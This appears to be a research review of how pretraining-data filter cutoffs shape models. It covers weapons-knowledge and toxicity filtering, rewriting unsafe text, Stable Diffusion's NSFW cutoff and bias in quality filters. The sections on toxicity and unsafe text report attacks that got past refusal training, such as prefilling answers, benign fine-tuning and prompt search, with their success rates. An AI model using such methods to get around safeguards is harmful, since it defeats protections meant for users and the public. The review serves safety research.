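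### Is medicine a fair stand-in?

Medicine overlaps with biology, a useful subject, much as weapons-related knowledge overlaps with ordinary science. Filtering also works better on larger models for some other subjects. When Roland and colleagues filtered out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

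Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which hurt performance on viral proteins more as model size increased, up to 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored that performance for at most about $80 of computing. Both teams mostly used existing categories to decide what to remove, so their results provide little evidence about weak classifiers.

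Dangerous knowledge is also far rarer than medicine, so a strict cutoff for it would be much less precise. In the example above, 27% of the tokens the stricter cutoff removed were medical. If the target were only 0.1% of the pool, about one in 300 removed tokens would belong to it.

Dangerous text may also be harder to recognise than medical text. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures. A classifier can learn that "catheter" is a medical word, but there may be no single word that distinguishes a dangerous laboratory procedure from a routine one. Rathi and Radford also had labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, which a lab wouldn't have when training its most capable model.

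Even a perfect medical classifier would only recognise text about medicine, which is not always the text that makes a model better at medicine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open problem whether models can learn dangerous skills from harmless text that passes a filter. One alternative is to score tokens by their measured influence on the model. *Bergson* (2026), which describes software for tracing what a model learned back to its training data, reports a small test of this. The researchers fine-tuned a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* on a mix that was mostly hazardous biology. Filtering out tokens by influence raised the loss on biology questions by 0.062, while filtering at random raised it by 0.003.

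## What happens to behaviour when toxic or explicit material is filtered more strictly?

A stricter toxicity cutoff makes a newly pretrained model write less toxic text, but it also makes the model worse at recognising toxicity. In one experiment, it also left the finished model easier to misuse. Developers still remove such material. *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes filtering "not safe for work" (NSFW) content out of the pretraining data and adding separate safety training later. How strict the filter should be depends partly on what the later training can fix.

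### Lacking knowledge and behaving well

A filter for weapons-related text is meant to keep the model ignorant. If a model never learned how to grow a dangerous virus, it can't explain how to do it, however a user phrases the question. Toxicity is different because insulting someone takes no special knowledge, and a model can pick up the words from novels, court reports and song lyrics. Developers want a model that could write an insult but doesn't. Many also want it to recognize insults, for example to moderate a forum or check its own replies. Learning to recognize them takes examples of toxic text, which a strict filter removes.

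A model trained on data with medical text filtered out could learn to refuse health questions by detecting unfamiliar words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* points out that this shortcut doesn't work for toxicity, because the filtered data still contains offensive words in harmless contexts. The model has to learn the difference between using a slur and reporting that someone else used one.

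### Toxic output falls as the cutoff tightens

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, ran an early controlled comparison of toxicity cutoffs. They scored the documents in C4 and The Pile with Perspective API, removed those above a cutoff, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest. They tried five cutoffs between 0.95 and 0.3, and an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06.

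To measure toxic output, the researchers gave each model the openings of web texts, generated 25 continuations of each, and calculated the share of openings for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. To measure detection, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and calculated how often it ranked a toxic text above a harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. They also fine-tuned the models to answer questions on a wide range of subjects. The table shows the results for C4, with detection averaged over four test sets.

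| Cutoff | Data kept | Toxic output, harmless openings | Toxic output, toxic openings | Detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% | baseline |
| 0.95 | 97.7% | 41.9% | 84.3% | 88.3% | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | 40.3% | 81.1% | 88.1% | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | 34.8% | 71.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 87.3% | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 60.8% | 19.8% | 55.0% | 84.3% | −2.7 |
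| Inverse, 0.06 | 92.2% | 49.6% | 87.8% | 90.1% | +1.7 |

The strictest cutoff more than halved toxic output from harmless openings. Detection fell by 4.6 points, but 3 of those points were lost in the last step, from 0.5 to 0.3. If that pattern is real, a cutoff of 0.5 reduces toxic output a fair amount with little loss of detection. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the results for The Pile were less regular, with toxic output from toxic openings rising from 80.4% at a cutoff of 0.9 to 83.3% at the stricter 0.7.

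The test is also partly circular, because Perspective scored both the training documents and the models' output. Removing harmless text that Perspective wrongly scores as toxic would still count as an improvement. Two years earlier, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind had checked for this problem in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) by asking people to rate the output too. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 filtered with Perspective at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of documents. By Perspective's scores, toxic output from harmless openings fell from 44% to 28%, 20% and 17%.

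The human raters agreed that filtering made the models less toxic on average. But when a heavily detoxified model produced text that Perspective scored above 0.75 for toxicity, they judged most of it harmless. Of the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Once a model is this heavily detoxified, a stricter cutoff may improve its score without improving its behaviour.

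Welbl and colleagues also tried filtering the output of a model trained on unfiltered data. The model wrote up to four continuations of each opening, stopping as soon as a separate classifier accepted one. If the classifier rejected all four, they used the one with the lowest toxicity score. This cut toxic output from harmless openings to 5%, compared with 17% for the strictest training filter.

The two teams' cutoffs are hard to compare, even though both applied Perspective to C4. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind kept 85% of documents at a cutoff of 0.2, while Longpre and colleagues kept only 61% of the data at the looser cutoff of 0.3. One reason is that Welbl and colleagues used a copy of C4 that already excluded every page with a word on a blocklist of obscenities. When Longpre and colleagues applied that blocklist to their own copy, it removed 21% of the data. Even if all of that data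 also scored above 0.3, the cutoff would keep at most 77% of the rest, so the blocklist can't explain the whole gap. Deduplication might explain some of it, and so might changes to Perspective, which its owner can update at any time.

### What else a toxicity filter removes

Question answering seems to depend on what the filter removes as well as how much. The inverse filter removed 8% of the data and improved question answering, while the 0.9 cutoff removed 5% and slightly worsened it. The smaller amount of text could also have contributed to the fall in question answering. Longpre and colleagues list one training length for all their large models, so at a cutoff of 0.3 the model would have gone through its text about 1.6 times as often as the unfiltered model did.

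The most toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as average and scored higher for quality. In The Pile, books had the most profanity and sexual content but also some of the highest quality scores. A toxicity filter therefore tends to remove long, well-written text along with the abuse. Applying a quality filter to C4 also made the models trained on it write more toxic text, so a developer who tightens a quality cutoff may need to test toxicity again.

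Welbl and colleagues saw a larger drop in performance at their strictest cutoff, which removed 78% of documents. The filtered model predicted C4 about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. On LAMBADA, the test of finishing passages from novels, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The filtered model's loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and 34% on the most toxic ones, and the increase also varied across dialects and social groups. Detection got slightly worse after filtering, with the F1 score of a classifier that used the model's internal activity falling from 0.78 to 0.73.

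*Dolma* (2024), which describes an open dataset of three trillion tokens, reports the opposite result for general ability. Two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for NSFW text, score each sentence separately so that a filter can remove a sentence and keep the rest of the page. The team tested two cutoffs by training models with 1.2 billion parameters.

| Cutoff | Text removed | General ability |
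|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.5% to 7.3% | Lower |
| 0.0004 | 29.1% to 34.9% | Generally higher |

The team chose 0.4 anyway, because the stricter cutoff would have left too few tokens to reach its target. The quality, toxicity and deduplication filters mostly removed different text, so together they removed more than expected. The team planned to start with more raw text next time and use stricter cutoffs.

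The two cutoffs differ by a factor of 1,000 because most sentences scored close to 0 or close to 1. Moving the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.6 would probably have changed little. To remove much more text, the team had to lower the cutoff almost to zero.

It isn't clear why strict filtering helped here and hurt in the earlier sweep. One possible reason is that removing single sentences keeps more of the useful text around them. A cutoff of 0.0004 must also catch many merely informal sentences, so it may work partly as a quality filter. The comparison measured general ability, so it doesn't show how much less toxic the stricter cutoff made the models.

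### Keeping toxic text and correcting the model later

Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers should prioritise a model's ability to identify toxicity during pretraining, since other methods can curb toxic output afterwards. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic training text makes those later methods work better. They added posts from 4chan, a loosely moderated forum, to a fixed amount of clean text from C4, so that the posts made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. They trained two models with about 1 billion parameters on each mix.

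Their explanation concerns how a model represents concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap. Kenneth Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j ≠ i

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. Suppose the directions for toxicity and for informal speech overlap by 0.8. Moving the model's activity one unit away from toxicity then also moves it 0.8 units away from informal speech, so the model loses some of its ability to write casually.

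In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature was more entangled than the others. As the researchers added training data containing it, its entanglement fell towards the average, about 0.8. By analogy, a model that rarely sees toxic text may mix up toxicity with something harmless.

For the larger models, they tested whether a simple classifier could detect toxicity from the activity of each attention head, a component that passes information between words. Average accuracy was about 0.9 points higher with 25% 4chan text than with none, and more heads gave very high accuracy. These results fit the explanation, but the average gain is small and accuracy is only an indirect sign of entanglement.

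The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Steering shifts the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model generates text. Fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers. The table shows the toxicity of each model's output on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about social groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. It also shows each model's loss on ordinary web text.

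| Later treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Polite instructions in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
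| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model at first but less toxic after every treatment. Medium and strong steering also damaged it more, so it is fairer to compare settings with similar losses. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model both gave a loss of nearly 2.9, with toxicity scores on ToxiGen of 19.8 and 8.2 respectively. On a second set of prompts, the same settings scored 13.3 and 14.3, so the 4chan model no longer had an advantage. The researchers had used ToxiGen to identify the heads that represented toxicity, which may partly explain why steering worked better on those prompts.

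The DPO results are more relevant to ordinary practice because they don't depend on steering. On the second set of prompts, toxicity after DPO was 29.7 with no 4chan text and 13.0 with 10% 4chan text. Results were about as good at 15% and worse at 20%. The 4chan text helped much less when the models were fine-tuned on conversations instead. The team also tested attacks that search for a prompt to make the model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, these attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance.

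Kenneth Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call it a definitive answer to whether developers should filter out toxic text. They added text from one extreme forum, 4chan, whereas a cutoff mostly decides what happens to borderline pages. Posts from 4chan may be easy for a model to distinguish from other text, and it might learn much less from the same amount of mildly rude web text. The researchers themselves advise developers to find the right share of toxic text by experiment.

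### Rewriting toxic text instead of removing it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, agree that a model needs some contact with unsafe material, but they rewrote that material first. They graded web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), using the higher of two classifiers' grades to miss fewer harmful pages. They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data.

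All the models also went through chat training with examples of refusing harmful requests, and harmful requests almost never succeeded afterwards. To see whether this would last, the researchers trained the models a little further on harmless school mathematics and tested them again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the raw text | 38.8% |
| Only pages graded 0 | 43.8% |
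| With pages graded 1 to 3 rewritten to add context | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on pages graded 4 and 5 added | 25.1% |
| With lessons about why such material is harmful added | 20.0% |

The strictest cutoff on the scale therefore gave the worst result. Maini and colleagues say that a model that never saw unsafe patterns didn't learn how to respond to them. That is plausible, but keeping only grade 0 also removed other kinds of text. Maini and colleagues themselves warn that training only on safe text can lose a lot of factual coverage. The comparison includes only the two extremes, so removing just grades 4 and 5 might have worked better than either.

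Rewriting did less well in *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which used an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects to control exactly what a model read. Saying what a drug does was always acceptable, even if it causes heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects. Telling someone who wanted to cause heart failure which drug would do it was harmful. The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters and taught them to refuse harmful questions. They then tried to get around the refusals by writing the start of the model's answer for it and by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

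| Treatment of the pretraining data | Success when the attacker starts the answer | Success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove harmful statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite harmful statements as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove every mention of a harmful effect | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Remove harmful statements and add safety judgements | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing the harmful statements wasn't enough, because a model that has read that a drug causes heart failure can infer the harmful statement from that fact. The broader filter prevented this, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. With the last method, which adds a short label of "safe" or "unsafe" after each stretch of text, accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%.

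The experiment gives good reason to worry about filters that are defined too narrowly or too broadly, but it doesn't settle the argument about toxicity. Harmful answers in the experiment depend on facts about drugs, so it is closer to a test of filtering dangerous knowledge than of filtering insults. A statement rewritten as a warning also still identifies the harmful drug, whereas rewriting an insult can remove what made it offensive.

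Jinhan Li and colleagues also tested their method on real web text. Their model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, resisted attacks better than one with ordinary pretraining and better than the model Maini and colleagues released. The two released recipes differ in more than their treatment of unsafe text, so the second comparison doesn't show that this treatment caused the improvement.

Other work from 2026 also favours adding good examples over relying on the removal of bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* found that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI improved models' behaviour more than only filtering out discussion of misbehaving AI, though it still supports removing especially harmful examples. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that, in normal use, models benefited from safety measures introduced at the start of pretraining or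 a fifth of the way through.

None of these studies applied the same full post-training to models trained at a series of toxicity cutoffs. That would be the most direct way to find the best cutoff for a finished assistant.

### Stable Diffusion's change of cutoff

Stability AI loosened its filter for unsafe images when it updated Stable Diffusion, its open image generator, in December 2022. The company used a classifier to estimate how likely each training image was to be unsafe, and removed those that scored above a cutoff. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card*, version 2.0 used a cutoff of 0.1 to remove explicit pornography. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card*, the company then trained the 2.0 model for another 55,000 steps at 0.1, followed by 155,000 steps at 0.98, a cutoff that removes only images the classifier rates as almost certainly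 unsafe.

The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reported that users objected to the strict filter, accusing the company of censorship and of restricting artistic freedom. The article also quotes a blunt summary of the choice behind the filter, "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW". The worry was presumably that a model trained on both could combine them. If so, the looser cutoff weakened the protection against this.

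Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) lists "less restrictive dataset filtering" as one of the differences from version 2.0, along with more data and more training. *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, a post by the machine-learning tools company Weights & Biases, explains that version 2.0's overly aggressive filter had left fewer people in the training images, so the model drew people badly even in innocent pictures, and that the update was a response to this criticism.

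The explanation makes sense, because a classifier for explicit images is more likely to give a higher score to a photograph of a swimmer than to one of a mountain, and a cutoff of 0.1 removes images with even fairly low scores. But only the two cutoffs and the extra training are documented. The link between the filter and badly drawn people comes from commentary and users' complaints. Version 2.1 can't confirm it either, because it had more training as well as a looser cutoff. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists 220,000 steps at 0.98 for the smaller version, on top of the 1.4 million steps that 2.0 had at 0.1, so only about 14% of its training used the looser cutoff.

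In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of controlled test that is missing for Stable Diffusion. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, then tested each model with 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 prompts written to elicit unsafe images.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
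|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

With ordinary prompts, about 1% of generated images were unsafe whatever the training data, so the training data made a difference only with prompts meant to elicit unsafe images. The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output when the dataset had 8 million images and 26.2% when it had 1 million.

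A much stricter filter, which removed every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, cut the data by 14.7% but lowered unsafe output only from 16.6% to 13.6%. Replacing the component that interprets the prompt with a version trained for safety lowered it more, from 16.6% to 9.6%, without the extra filtering. A model can apparently combine safe parts into an unsafe picture, much as the drug model derived harmful answers from acceptable facts.

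Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of image quality from filtering. This is consistent with the complaints about Stable Diffusion 2.0, because their three quality measures cover all kinds of image and could miss a decline limited to people. The safety benefit was also easily lost. When the model trained without unsafe images was fine-tuned on a small set of entirely safe photographs, its unsafe output rose by 8.7 points, more than twice the reduction from filtering out the original 1.2%.

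## Whose writing and which subjects does a stricter cutoff remove?

A stricter cutoff removes more of whatever the filter scores low, which can include particular people's writing and particular subjects as well as bad text. Which people and subjects lose the most text depends mainly on the filter, and the cutoff determines how much the mix changes. For example, C4's blocklist of obscenities removes more text about women than about men, while some quality filters do the reverse. Most of the evidence comes from counting or scoring documents, and only a few experiments show an effect on trained models.

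### Equal quality, unequal scores

Suppose a pool has 10,000 pages from each of two groups of writers. The pages are equally good, but the first group's scores average 50 and the second group's average 45 because the second group writes less formally. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Minimum score | Kept, first group | Kept, second group | Gap in retention | Second group's share of kept pages |
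|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8,413 | 6,915 | 15 points | 45% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 3,085 | 19 points | 38% |
| 60 | 1,587 | 668 | 9 points | 30% |
| 70 | 228 | 62 | 2 points | 21% |

As the cutoff gets stricter, the gap between the two groups' retention rates widens and then narrows, because the filter eventually keeps very little from either group. But the second group's share of the kept pages, and so of the model's training text, falls at every step.

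Removal rates give the opposite impression, so an audit that reported only those could make the strict cutoff look fairer. At a cutoff of 40, the filter removes 31% of the second group's pages, almost twice the 16% it removes from the first group. At 70, it removes 99% of the second group's pages and 98% of the first group's.

Average scores can also be misleading. If the second group's scores had a standard deviation of 15, about 480 of its pages would pass a cutoff of 70, twice as many as from the first group. A cutoff of 40 would still remove more pages from the second group than from the first. These differences can occur even when scores are well calibrated over the whole pool, because scores that are too low for one group can offset scores that are too high for another.

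### Subjects that gain and lose

Penedo and colleagues measured how their educational filter, which keeps documents graded 3 or higher, changed the mix of subjects in FineWeb. They sampled 50,000 documents each from FineWeb and the filtered version, FineWeb-Edu, found the 100 densest clusters of similar documents, and had a language model name them. The shares of education and learning and of history, culture and politics grew. The shares of business, finance and law, of entertainment, film and theatre, and of places, travel and real estate shrank. The comparison covers only one cutoff, so it doesn't show how much smaller the shift would have been at grade 2.

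The same grading scale can favour different subjects in different languages. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2026) trained a Romanian classifier on FineWeb-Edu's scale and kept pages that scored at least 3.5. Food and dining had a similar share of the unfiltered text in Romanian and English, but filtering raised its share in Romanian and lowered it in English. The filtered Romanian text also had much less science, mathematics and technology. Each language had its own classifier, so the difference may come from the classifiers as well as the pages. The researchers report that cutoffs from 2.0 to 4.0 would leave between 31.6 billion and 2.7 billion tokens, but they measured the subjects of the filtered text only at 3.5.

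### What word lists remove

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without its blocklist, which includes "sex" and "porn". They estimated each page's variety of English with a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places the tweets came from. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

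Much of the removed text was not what the list was meant to catch. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation.

The dialect figures are less certain than they look. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same dialect model on C4 and asked three native speakers of African American Language to check some of the results. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 50% and 60%, but they found those features in only 23% of the texts to which it gave more than 90%. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, so some of the 42% may be keyword spam.

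This audit tests the choice of filter, not the effect of moving a cutoff, because a single listed word is enough to remove a page. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) shows how much that choice matters. Stranisci and Hardmeier found named people in five samples of about 103,000 web pages each, looked up their gender and origin, and calculated the share of mentions that each of seven filters would remove. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and some ethnic minorities in Western ones.

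| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on WebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most holds for the blocklist and most of the toxicity classifiers, but not for the two quality filters, which removed far more text and affected women less than men. If the blocklist and the WebText filter acted independently, a developer who used both would keep 64% of the mentions of Western women and 54% of those of Western men.

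A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), found that C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Both rates are high because the sample contained only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged slightly fewer of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%). Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged text they read, but the researchers had picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure doesn't apply to flagged text in general.

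### What quality and language filters favour

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier, whose examples of good text were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. They used it to score 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 US high schools, then compared the average scores of 968 of those schools with data on the schools and their areas. Scores were higher at larger schools and in wealthier, better-educated and more urban places.

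Each effect is small, but they add up. With the other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values goes with a rise of one point on a 100-point scale, as does an increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees. The regression predicts a gap of about 12 points between a school in an entirely urban county and one in an entirely rural county if 60% of adults near the urban school have degrees, compared with 20% near the rural one, and the urban school has four times the home values and four times the students. All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so many individual schools won't fit the pattern.

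Subject had a larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. The score also had little to do with other measures of quality. Reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, and in essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiners' marks did.

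*AboutMe* collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to identify details such as the owner's interests, occupation and country, and ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. Subject again strongly affected quality scores. Classifiers trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia favoured news sites, while one trained on Wikipedia itself favoured research, film and music. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower.

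Organisations' pages did worse than individuals' pages. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. The researchers had expected organisations to do better because they can afford editors.

Language filters tended to give pages from Asia low scores, even after the researchers controlled for subject. One filter, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Local names can make English text look foreign to these classifiers, and some pages mix languages or include translations. All the pages had already scored at least 0.5 for English, so the audit misses any English pages that scored lower. The researchers found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP.

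### Moving the cutoff

*AboutMe* also tested two cutoffs on the same classifiers, one that removed roughly the bottom 10% of pages and one that kept only the top 10%. With a copy of GPT-3's classifier, the strict cutoff kept 27% of pages from news and media sites, which raised their share of the data 2.7-fold. The loose cutoff would have raised it by only a ninth even if it had kept every news page, because it kept about 90% of all pages. *AboutMe* lists the subjects kept at the highest rates under the strict cutoff and those removed at the highest rates under the loose one, but its main results don't show how a subject that lost share at one cutoff fared at the other.

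GPT-3's random rule has a similar effect. If two student articles score 0.50 and 0.38, a gap as large as the one predicted for the two schools, the rule keeps them 67% and 62% of the time at α = 1. At OpenAI's α = 9, it keeps them 2.6% and 1.3% of the time, so the first is twice as likely to stay.

The largest measured shift comes from FineWeb-Edu. Deas and colleagues classified 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb as African American Language, but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu. Documents classified this way were about a thirtieth as likely as the average document to pass the educational filter. Both figures come from the same unreliable dialect model, though. Some of the documents it labelled as African American Language may be keyword lists, which an educational filter should remove, so the drop for people's real writing could be smaller.

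Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on web text, and 13 gave the dialect lower average scores than White Mainstream English. Loosening the cutoff would restore only a little writing in the dialect, though, since it made up just 0.18% of documents even in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered web dataset.

### Effects on trained models

Dataset builders can reply that a filter is meant to find text useful for training, not to represent everyone who writes online. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) describe better task performance as the typical goal of data curation. FineWeb-Edu met that goal in Penedo and colleagues' longer runs, raising accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on the school science test ARC. Removal doesn't always harm the writers either, since some would rather not have their work used for training.

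This defence depends on which tests the builders choose. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge evaluating their models only on academic benchmarks, and Deas and colleagues note that such benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American Language.

Penedo and colleagues also measured perplexity on other kinds of text, which is more direct evidence of what the models lost. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, while models trained on FineWeb were generally better at predicting broad web collections, Reddit, 4chan, the social network Gab and tweets in African American English. The strict filter changed what the models learned, but the FineWeb-Edu models did worse on so many kinds of social media that we can't tell how much of the effect came from dialect and how much from informal writing. Welbl and colleagues found that toxicity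 filtering raised loss by different amounts across dialects and social groups, which is closer to a test of unequal effects. Neither study tested whether a finished assistant would serve some groups worse.

The evidence on subjects is better. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 subjects and 24 formats, such as tutorials and news articles, and trained 1-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens each. Matching the FineWeb-Edu filter's mix of subjects and formats, without using its scores to pick individual pages, gave up to 84% of that filter's improvement. Matching the DCLM filter's mix worked considerably less well, so its benefit must come more from the pages it picks within each category.

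Some subjects that filters remove are useful for other tests. The best data mix for MMLU had far more science and technology, while the best mix for HellaSwag had more text about home and hobbies and about fashion and beauty. In *AboutMe*, sites about homes were among those that the copy of GPT-3's classifier removed most often.

Wettig and colleagues then chose a mix to suit both tests and applied the FineWeb-Edu classifier separately within each category, so each category had its own cutoff.

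| Selection | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 30.3 | 57.5 | 71.3 | 51.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier, one cutoff | 34.3 | 56.0 | 69.9 | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier, separate cutoffs | 34.2 | 62.5 | 73.3 | 56.2 |

The separate cutoffs kept the gain on MMLU and turned small losses on HellaSwag and PIQA into gains. Tuning the mix on MMLU and HellaSwag gave this method an advantage on those two tests, but PIQA was not used for tuning. A single cutoff for all subjects therefore seems to reduce performance somewhat, as well as variety. Separate cutoffs by subject would not protect writers whose pages score lower than others on the same subject, as pages from Asia did with the language filters.

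## What do developers disclose about their cutoffs?

Builders of open datasets often publish enough detail for someone else to apply the same cutoff or try a different one. Companies with the most widely used models usually describe their filters in a few sentences and give almost no numbers. New rules in the EU and California require developers to publish more about their training data, but not their cutoffs.

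### What it takes to reproduce a cutoff

Someone who wants to rebuild a filtered dataset, or check whether its filter removed too much, needs:

- the exact version of the classifier, because retraining it changes the scores
- the definition of good or harmful text behind its training labels
- the unit it scores, such as a document, chunk or sentence, and how it combines the scores of several chunks
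- the cutoff, including any rounding (FineWeb-Edu's minimum grade of 3 is a raw score of about 2.5)
- the distribution of scores in the pool
- the retention rate, in documents or tokens
- the other cutoffs the developer tried, and how the models trained with them performed

Readers who want to reproduce a cutoff also need the same pool of data. Many developers train on Common Crawl, which releases new snapshots regularly. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reviewed descriptions of training data from 38 companies and projects in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and found that most developers name Common Crawl without giving the version they used.

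Anthropic's experiment with weapons-related text shows why publishing the cutoff isn't enough. Chen and colleagues published the cutoff, 0.939, and its effect on test scores, but not the classifier, the distribution of its scores or the share of documents it removed. They describe the classifier only as a fine-tuned language model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. They read some of the flagged documents and found that these matched the kind of content they wanted to remove. This was a rough check of precision, and they gave no figure for it. It can't detect harmful documents that the classifier missed.

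In a pool of 1,000,000 documents, one classifier might score 500 documents (0.05%) above 0.939, while another might score 50,000 (5%) above it. The same cutoff could therefore remove very different shares of the pool. If Chen and colleagues had reported that they removed, say, 1% of documents, another developer could remove the 1% that a different classifier scored highest. The two filters would not remove exactly the same documents, but they would be equally strict by that measure.

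### What open projects release

Open projects differ in which of these items they publish.

| Project | Cutoff | Share of data | Other cutoffs tested | Available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Grade 3 out of 5 | Keeps 8% of tokens | Grades 2 and 4 | Data, code, classifier, small test models |
| DCLM | Top 10% | Keeps 10% of documents | Top 15% and 20% | Data, classifier |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 0.0105 and 0.5 | Removes 4.96% and 2.02% of annealing documents | No published comparison of the two | Models trained with each cutoff |
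| RedPajama-V2 | Left to the user | Left to the user | Left to the user | Data with quality scores |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.939 | Not given | Several, shown as a curve | Results only |

Released code is useful even when a paper states the cutoff. The FineWeb paper gives one of its cutoffs as 0.1 in one place and 0.01 in another, and anyone can check the code to see which one was used. Releasing models lets outsiders run comparisons that the developer left out, such as the one between O'Brien and colleagues' two cutoffs.

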